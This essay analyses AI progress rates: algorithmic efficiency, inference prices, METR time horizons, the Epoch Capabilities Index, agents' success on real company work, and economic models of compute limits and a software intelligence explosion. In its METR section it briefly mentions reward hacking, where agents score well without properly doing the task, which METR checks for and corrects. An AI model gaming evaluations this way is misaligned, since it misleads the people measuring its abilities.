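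Since GPT-2's release in 2019, efficiency at this model size has grown about 1.6-fold a year with the data held fixed, according to Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. Nearly all the speedup in the competition came from using fewer FLOP. Running the same operations faster contributed a factor of only about 1.1. The improvements helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model almost as much as the small one, so they do not seem to depend on scale within this range. But frontier models are far larger, and the competition's founder expects that some of the tricks will not work on them.

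Training costs show a similar trend. Andrej Karpathy, whose code the speedrun started from, calculated in January 2026 that the cost of training a model to GPT-2's level had fallen 600-fold in seven years, from about $43,000 to $73 (Willison, 2026). That is a 2.5-fold fall each year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes, a sceptic about rapid algorithmic progress, attributes about a factor of 6 to hardware. The remaining factor of 100 works out to about 1.9-fold a year.

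### Can algorithms make up for slower chip growth?

The table combines these estimates with 2.5-fold annual growth in chip capacity. The estimates do not all measure the same thing, and several have wide uncertainty intervals.

| Estimate | Efficiency growth per year | Doubling time of effective compute in days |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, if their rate is nine times too high | 1.1× | 245 |
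| *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, recipes only | 1.24× | 224 |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, core algorithms since 2018 | 1.3× | 215 |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, recipes and data | 1.57× | 185 |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, fixed data | 1.6× | 182 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, extrapolated | 2.1× | 153 |
| Tadepalli, pooled estimate | 2.5× | 138 |
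| Ho and colleagues | 2.8× | 129 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | 6× | 93 |
| Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess | 10× | 79 |

At the current rate of chip growth, most estimates of efficiency gains imply that effective compute will keep doubling about every 200 days. The exceptions either leave out gains from better data or apply Whitfill's correction, and even these imply a doubling time under 250 days. If new chip capacity grew only 1.7-fold a year, efficiency would have to grow 2.1-fold a year to keep the 200-day pace, which is faster than the small-scale experiments found.

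Some improvements can also be counted twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilization drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. Byrnes suspects that some developers count this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although the larger number of chips already accounts for the extra compute. The same can happen when engineers adapt training to a narrower number format, if the chip's higher peak speed already includes the gain.

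### Why inference prices fall at such different rates

Training efficiency determines how much compute it takes to build a model, and inference efficiency determines how much it takes to use one. One can improve while the other gets worse, as when developers train small models for longer than usual so that they take less compute to run.

Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one, also lowers the cost of inference. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took 3% of the larger model's training compute, but someone had to train the larger model first. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason that a fixed level of performance keeps getting cheaper to use.

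In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues measured the price of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and software engineering tests between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used. Among the best-value models, the price fell about 5- to 10-fold a year.

Part of that decline came from competition between sellers. To reduce its effect, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which any cloud company can offer, and found that prices fell about 4.6-fold a year. They attributed a factor of about 1.4 to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of roughly three for algorithms. The 90% intervals run from about 1.4 to 8. The result also depends on looking only at the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the same calculation gives a 1.9-fold improvement for mathematics and none for science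 questions.

Prices fell much faster at high levels of performance. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, they fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. A likely reason is that only large, expensive models can reach a high score at first, and developers then find ways to reach it with smaller ones. Small models can already reach lower scores, so there is less room for those prices to fall.

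Epoch AI reports an even wider range, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues give several reasons why such estimates exceed theirs:

- The higher estimates compare prices per token, but newer reasoning models use many more tokens per answer.
- They include 2023, when the market was new and prices may have fallen unusually fast.
- They fit each trend to far fewer models, so a few price cuts can have a large effect.

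Meanwhile, the cost of using the best available model to reach the record score rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because developers used larger models and longer reasoning. On the science questions, progress was only about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of running the test fixed.

Multiplying growth in computing capacity by gains in algorithmic efficiency makes more sense for work at a fixed level of quality. If inference capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and each task needs a third as much compute as the year before, the number of tasks the world's chips can do grows 7.5-fold a year. The quality of the best models does not necessarily improve at the same rate.

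### Efficiency doublings and diminishing returns

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that progress depends on improving efficiency again and again, because each additional unit of compute reduces a model's loss by less than the one before. The starting point is a scaling law for compute alone:

L ≈ E + K × C^(−κ)

L and E are again the loss and the part of it that scaling cannot remove, C is compute, and K and κ are constants. With Lu's value of 0.063 for κ, doubling compute reduces the excess loss, L − E, by only 4.3%. Halving it takes about 16 doublings, or 60,000 times as much compute. At the 200-day pace, that would take almost nine years.

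Lu then assumes that developers have the same physical resources every year, such as a fixed supply of power, and that efficiency doubles r times a year. Efficiency here covers hardware, software and algorithms together. The share of the initial excess loss that remains after t years is

X(t) = (1 + (2^(r × t) − 1) / (r × ln 2))^(−κ)

The fraction inside the brackets is the compute added over t years, relative to the starting amount. The table shows the excess loss that remains after ten years. The last column uses κ = 0.154, the value Hoffmann and colleagues found in their experiments.

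| Efficiency doublings per year | Basis for the rate | Excess loss left, κ = 0.063 | Excess loss left, κ = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No improvement | 86% | 69% |
| 0.5 | Moore's law | 75% | 50% |
| 0.75 | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 69% | 41% |
| 1.825 | The 200-day pace | 46% | 15% |
| 4.1 | Price of GPT-3.5-level performance, 2022–2024 | 18% | 1.5% |

The choice of κ matters as much as the rate of doubling. With the higher κ, doubling at the Moore's law rate achieves nearly as much as doubling every 200 days does with Lu's κ. Lu also warns that the rates are not directly comparable, because one comes from training image models and another from the price of using a language model.

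The formula shows why progress would slow without efficiency gains, but not whether developers will find them. Larger budgets can also substitute for those gains for a while, as they have so far. With a fixed power supply, developers would have to rely on better chips and algorithms. If computing per watt improves 1.34-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency improves threefold, their combined efficiency doubles every 182 days. If algorithms improve only 1.6-fold a year, as in the speedrun, doubling takes 332 days.

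## Whether measured AI ability doubles at the same pace

METR's time horizon has doubled almost exactly every 200 days since 2019, and faster than that since 2023. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rises by a roughly constant number of points a year instead of doubling. Data on real work inside AI companies suggest that agents are reliable only on much shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply.

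### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. It measures how long each task takes a person by paying professionals with about five years' experience to attempt it, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It averages their successful times using the geometric mean, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

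METR then connects the AI model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its work. Staff adjust the scaffold using a few practice tasks, then run the agent six times on each task in the main set. They also look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without doing the task properly, and correct the scores when they find it.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. One way to write it is

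P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where P is the probability of success, t the time a person needs, and b a number that describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is exactly 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

For example, METR first measured the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points give a b of about 0.58, so the odds of success fall by a third each time the task length doubles. The curve predicts success on 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks.

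At 99% reliability, the same curve would give a horizon of less than seven seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that 50% horizons were about five times as long as 80% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio was almost eleven. METR still finds that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates.

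### Three growth rates from one series

METR's estimate of the growth rate depends strongly on the starting year and, for recent years, also on the tasks. The table gives doubling times in days, with intervals where METR published them.

| Period | Original tasks | Revised tasks, January 2026 | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) | 6.9× |
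| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17× |

On the revised tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes. After one year of growth, that would become 19 hours at the slowest rate, 37 hours at the middle rate and 92 hours at the fastest.

For the January update, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The changes lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, which made the trend steeper. The horizon of the first GPT-4 version fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes.

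From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on the original tasks, doubling every 172 days, and 91-fold on the revised tasks, doubling every 151 days. METR thinks the revised tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also moved to new testing software, but this had much less effect than the change in tasks.

The long-run rate did not change, partly because METR kept its old estimates for models before 2023. The faster rate since 2023 is probably not just noise, because its whole interval lies below 196 days. But it is based on only 11 record-setting models, and METR gives no interval for the rate since 2024.

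The speed-up coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Part of it may be temporary. Developers could increase compute for reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of the total, but they can't do so once it takes up much of their training budget.

The scale itself is another possible cause. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people about 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

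The leading models crossed this easy range in 2023 and 2024, which probably made their progress look faster than it was. But growth stayed fast afterwards. On METR's revised tasks, the time horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every 113 days.

### Errors in the human times

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may come from only a few people or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, added this uncertainty to the analysis. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons were much less certain. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

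The growth rate is more robust because an error that affects all tasks equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. But an error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the slope. For example, if METR's stronger professionals did the harder tasks, the times for those tasks would be too short, and the true horizon would have grown faster than METR estimated. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

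### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it solves. If the model solves most of the longest tasks, curves that reach 50% at very different task lengths fit the results about equally well. Human completion times are also least certain for long tasks. In the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

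METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or about two years of growth at the 200-day pace. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had affected its published horizons. The January figures predate this correction. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 131-day trend reaches 16 hours in June 2026, so these tasks cannot show whether growth continued at that rate in the second half of the year.

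Some people have used other measures to extend the series. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, estimated from Anthropic's internal capability index that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate fits the 131-day trend, but he assumes that the old relationship between the index and the time horizon still holds for tasks much longer than METR could measure well.

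### What METR has published since

METR tried to extend the range of its tests in a report of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities continue to improve exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

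In one of the new tests, METR asked models to design evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning is harder to use on such work because no program can score it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who doubts that benchmark progress quickly carries over to the wider economy, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

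In July, METR also introduced a measure in dollars, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper than the person only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first test on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which each of six models could spend up to $10,000 on making an already highly optimized training program faster. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the program by about 1% and 1.5%. Six models on one task are too few to estimate a doubling time.

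### An index that rises in a straight line

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks. Its statistical model estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and the expected score depends on the gap between them. This lets Epoch AI compare models tested on different benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

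Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates growth at about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without step-by-step reasoning. The individual scores are consistent with the lower figure. The index rose 14.6 points, or 6.2 a year, between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Kimi K2, a model without step-by-step reasoning, in July 2025.

Epoch AI found that the best AI score rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before. It compares this with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024.

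The next table shows the two measures for the same models, with METR's revised horizons.

| Model | Release | Epoch index | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 142 | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose 24 points and the time horizon grew 61-fold, so each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about four points. A common rule of thumb for the 80% horizon is five points per doubling.

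With these conversions, 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles every 107 to 130 days, and 6 points a year means it doubles every 250 to 300 days. Doubling every 200 days would take roughly 7 to 9 points a year. By this measure, the best models have improved faster than the 200-day pace, while models without step-by-step reasoning have improved more slowly.

### How the scale decides whether progress looks exponential

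A quantity doubles at a constant rate when its logarithm rises in a straight line. METR fits its curve to the logarithm of the time humans take to complete tasks, then reports the time itself, so steady gains on the underlying scale appear as exponential growth. Epoch AI reports scores on its model's underlying scale. If it reported the odds of answering a typical benchmark question correctly, steady gains would also appear as exponential growth, because each extra point multiplies those odds by a fixed factor.

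Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure can show whether AI ability itself is growing exponentially. That would require a scale on which each unit means the same improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. Benchmarks measure something related to ability, but they can stretch some parts of the range and compress others. In Fithian's result, for example, the same tenfold increase in task length is a small improvement in one part of the range and a large one in another.

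This objection also applies to claims of acceleration, because a different scale could straighten the 2024 bend or make it sharper. It matters less if the question is about the measured quantity itself, such as how long a programming task an agent can take over. Hours are a sensible unit for that question, and the length of such tasks has doubled many times. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons.

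METR's data up to March 2025 fit an exponential trend much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates toward infinity. METR has not fitted an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of an S-shaped curve also looks like exponential growth, so the good fit is only weak evidence about how long the growth will last.

A third scale is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and is closely related to the loss in scaling laws. OpenAI has published this figure for its models. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the time horizon rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, so it misses most of what reasoning and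 reinforcement learning added in those years. OpenAI also used a small amount of test text, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artifact.

### Real work at OpenAI and Google

In November 2026 Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that such benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He used success rates that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published for tasks their staff give to AI agents. He calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

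Estimates of METR's 80% horizon from the Epoch index are about 6 hours, which is 41 times Google's figure, and about 9 hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's. By the same comparison, *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, was more than 100 times too high. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies, so the gap is widening.

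Others support his critique, including Hanania in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*. Hanania was answering a critic who argued that METR's time horizon, the Epoch index and other measures all show rapid exponential growth, and that if these trends continue, very powerful AI will arrive soon.

One reply to Naam is that the two sets of times come from different kinds of workers. METR's professionals are new to the project, like freelancers or recent hires, while OpenAI's and Google's researchers know their own work well. Naam acknowledges that METR expected an expert to be up to ten times as fast. If experts were a full ten times as fast, the remaining gap would be about three- to fourfold, or roughly a year of growth at the 200-day pace.

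A constant 33-fold gap would put real work about five doublings behind the benchmark, or around 1,000 days at the 200-day pace, but real work would still improve just as fast. Naam's claim about growth is therefore the stronger one. Figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* allow a partial check.

| Time a person would need | Agents' success in March 2026 | Agents' success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
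| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they can handle at this level of reliability therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as the 200-day pace.

Fitting METR's type of curve to these four numbers gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours and 10 minutes in October, a doubling about every 150 days. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, and at that pace it would take more than a year and a half to double. Agents became much better at hard tasks but hardly more reliable on short ones, so both Naam and his opponents can find support in the same data.

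The calculation is rough. Each month's curve is drawn through only two points, so its shape can't be checked, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of task lengths in the table. Researchers may also give agents harder or vaguer tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. On the other hand, agents did not always succeed alone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in OpenAI's earlier figures, for January to July, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

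Results also depend heavily on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that freelancers were paid to do. Evaluators judge whether the agent's result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

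These two results show how much the choice of scale matters.

| Measure | October 2025 | November 2026 | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 2.5% | 41.3% | Doubles about every three months |
| Odds of success | 1 to 39 | 1 to 1.4 | Double in slightly less than three months |
| Failure rate | 97.5% | 58.7% | Halves in about a year and a half |

The success rate can double only once more, but the odds of success could keep doubling indefinitely, with each doubling adding fewer completed projects. The failure rate may be the most useful measure for a client because it shows how much work still needs a person.

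The latest jump also came largely from one model, Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic lists about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at high effort, which lets the model use more compute per project, so part of the gain may have come from the extra inference compute.

The index is still evidence that fast progress is not confined to artificial benchmarks. But a freelance project usually has a written brief and a definite end product, whereas a researcher's task often depends on knowledge of earlier experiments and conversations with colleagues. So agents could keep improving quickly on freelance projects but remain unreliable at much of the work inside a company.

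## What economic models predict if compute slows

Time horizons have grown at least as fast as the 200-day pace, but compute was growing quickly too. Economic models can estimate how much of the progress depended on compute and what would happen if compute grew more slowly. Their estimates differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about whether the discovery of better algorithms is limited by chips for experiments or by the work of researchers, which AI systems might eventually do themselves.

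### Why time horizon may grow in proportion to compute

Whitfill and colleagues start from two equations. In the first, time horizon depends on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency. The function F converts effective compute, A × C, into a time horizon.

The second equation is a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

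dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency improves, ∝ means "is proportional to", and E is the compute used for experiments. The constant λ describes how much running more experiments speeds up research, and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Both are positive.

The result follows in three steps, with g standing for a yearly growth rate:

1. Dividing the second equation by A gives the percentage growth of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If algorithms improve very quickly, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows. If they improve slowly, the opposite happens. Growth therefore settles where both rise at the same rate, which gives g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E).
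2. From the first equation, g(Y) = γ × (g(C) + g(A)). The number γ is the percentage by which time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.
3. If a developer always divides its research compute R between training and experiments in the same proportion, C and E both grow as fast as R. Combining the first two steps then gives g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(R).

Time horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model is possible only if γ was constant. It could in principle change as models improve, but if it stays constant, halving the growth rate of research compute also halves the growth rate of time horizon.

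Suppose research compute has been doubling every 200 days and slows to doubling every 276 days, the current rate for new chip capacity. The doubling time of the time horizon would then lengthen in the same proportion, from 196 days to about 270 days (196 × 276 / 200). Over ten years, the time horizon would grow about 12,000-fold instead of 400,000-fold.

A slowdown in compute growth takes time to have its full effect. At recent growth rates, algorithmic progress moves halfway to its new rate within months, but the adjustment takes longer when compute grows more slowly.

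### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If γ is constant and the algorithms stay the same, a graph of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods.

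They measured the Llama models' time horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other time horizons from benchmark scores. This gave 30 data points over about four orders of magnitude of compute. They then fitted lines with one shared slope, allowing a different starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for starting levels (R² = 0.906).

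The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the larger models with too little data for their size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss with the best balance of model size and data. This raised the R² to 0.949, but some flattening remained.

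The adjusted slope gives a γ of about 0.45. If algorithms stayed the same, ten times as much training compute would make the time horizon about 2.8 times as long, and doubling the time horizon would take 4.6 times as much compute. Combined with past growth in compute and time horizon, this slope implies that algorithmic efficiency improved about 3.5-fold a year, though the 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

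The test supports the first equation but provides little evidence about the second. Because it holds algorithms fixed, it can't show whether a shortage of chips would slow the discovery of better algorithms. It also covers only two model families, a small sample, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive.

### A delay from 2029 to 2033

Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's research compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then much more slowly.

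AI agents would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than on the old trend. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter today, so more of the doublings it still needs would fall in the period of slow growth.

These delays could be too short if the flattening among the larger models is real. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute rises, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

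Time horizons have since grown faster than the trend in the forecast. If they kept doubling every 131 days, the rate METR found for the years since 2023, the 50% horizon would reach a month of work, about 167 hours, around September 2027, before a slowdown in 2028 could delay it. It is uncertain what this would mean in practice, because METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human work requires collaboration (METR, 2026).

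The faster growth also challenges the model. If time horizon must grow in proportion to research compute, shortening its doubling time from 196 to 131 days requires compute to grow 1.5 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Public data do not show this, but they are too incomplete to rule it out. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos Preview's jump in ability may have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. The shift toward reinforcement learning could also have temporarily raised γ.

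### Adding human researchers

The second equation leaves out researchers, so hiring more of them would have no effect on algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues chose this assumption partly for simplicity. In an appendix, they add research labor, L:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

The constant α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labor relative to experiments. Time horizon then grows at the rate

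g(Y) = γ × [(1 + (1 − α) × λ/β) × g(R) + α × (λ/β) × g(L)]

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, estimates α at 0.67 and λ/β at 0.95 for OpenAI. With these values and OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would reduce time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

In the earlier example, the doubling time would lengthen from 196 days to about 256 instead of 270. If staff grew 2.4-fold a year, close to the rate Tadepalli uses for frontier developers, the doubling time would be about 247 days. Human researchers therefore make only a modest difference. Labor has twice the weight of experiments in this equation, but compute contributes through both training and experiments, and it grows faster than staff.

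But a slowdown in compute might also lead companies to hire fewer researchers, since both depend on the same investment. If growth in compute and in the number of researchers slowed by the same proportion, growth in the time horizon would too.

### If AI supplies the research labor

The result changes much more if AI systems can do the researchers' work. The amount of AI labor then depends on how many chips run AI researchers and how efficiently the models use those chips. Better algorithms increase the amount of AI labor, which leads to even better algorithms.

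Suppose AI does all the research work, and L grows as fast as A × R. The growth of algorithmic efficiency becomes

g(A) = (λ/β) / (1 − α × λ/β) × g(R)

With the same constants, algorithmic efficiency grows 2.6 times as fast as compute on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.95 times in the original model. The table shows all three versions applied to the earlier example. Each starts from a time horizon that doubles every 196 days while compute doubles every 200 days.

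| Source of research labor | Time-horizon doubling if compute slows to 276 days | If compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| None, experiments only | 270 days | Growth fades toward zero |
| Human staff, growing 1.6-fold a year | 256 days | About 3.5 years |
| AI systems | 116 days | Growth fades toward zero |

Time horizon would grow faster than before despite the slowdown in compute, but it would still depend on compute. If α × λ/β exceeds 1, however, progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of chips, because each improvement in algorithms would speed up research by more than enough to offset the next one being harder to find. People call this a software intelligence explosion. With α at 0.67, it requires λ/β to be above about 1.5. Tadepalli lists published estimates of similar ratios between about 0.8 and 4, so we can't tell from them whether λ/β is high enough.

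More efficient algorithms might also let the same chips run more experiments. If experiments benefited as much as AI labor, the threshold for λ/β would fall from 1.5 to 1, close to the estimate of 0.95. A small error in that estimate could then change whether the model predicts that progress accelerates or fades.

### Can labor replace experiments?

These calculations assume that more labor can always make up for fewer experiments. In the labor equation, enough researchers could produce any rate of progress with a single chip, which is implausible.

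A more flexible formula sets research input equal to (½ × E^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, each input eventually limits how much adding more of the other can help. Starting from equal amounts of both, with compute fixed, unlimited labor raises research input 32-fold when ρ is −0.2, but only twofold when ρ is −1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a similar limit, about 30-fold, for −0.2. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers could not exceed that limit without more compute, though a 30-fold speed-up would still be enormous.

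The evidence on ρ is contradictory. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Researchers and compute can easily replace each other in one version of the analysis, but hardly at all in another, which accounts for the fact that useful experiments may have to be about as large as frontier training runs. The size of useful experiments matters because frontier experiments get more expensive as models grow, even if small ones get cheaper.

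Tadepalli studies the case that the original model by Whitfill and colleagues excludes, in which AI labor improves algorithms while compute and human staff stay fixed. Progress accelerates only if AI takes over research tasks fast enough and comes to use little enough compute per task to do them in large quantities. Otherwise, either the remaining human tasks slow research or there are too few AI workers.

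Efficiency is the more likely constraint. In the central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the next doubling. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for uncertain data. The model also omits shortages of compute for training and experiments, which are the limits that concern Whitfill and colleagues.

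Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate that progress sustains itself if a one-point increase in the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the recent effect at 9%, based on a survey of Anthropic's engineers that they think exaggerates the benefit. They believe the effect is growing, so they do not rule out an acceleration soon.

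Cunningham and colleagues also show how AI labor could fail to help even if it produced excellent algorithms. Earlier experiments suggest that many algorithmic gains are larger in larger training runs. In the extreme case they consider, ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms don't help until training compute catches up. But researchers may have found mainly algorithms that help more in larger runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work better with a fixed amount of compute.

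### MacAskill and Moorhouse's 10,000-fold projection

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect much faster progress without assuming that compute keeps its present pace. They project that training compute can grow about 10,000-fold before power and other limits stop it, probably within a decade. Spread over ten years, that is 2.5-fold growth a year, or a doubling about every 275 days. Doubling every 200 days would give 310,000-fold growth over the same ten years.

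If AI systems don't help with research, they expect algorithmic progress to slow along with compute growth. They assume the two growth rates keep their present ratio, which is the same kind of link as in the second equation of Whitfill and colleagues. In their faster scenario, AI systems improve algorithms enough to create a feedback loop.

The table shows their average yearly growth rates. The last column is calculated from METR's long-run trend, on the assumption that time horizon grows in proportion to effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

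| Scenario | Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Time-horizon doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates when they wrote | 4.5× | 3× | 13.5× | 196 days |
| Next decade, no feedback loop | 2.5× | 2× | 5× | About 320 days |
| Next decade, software feedback loop | 2.5× | 8× | 20× | About 170 days |

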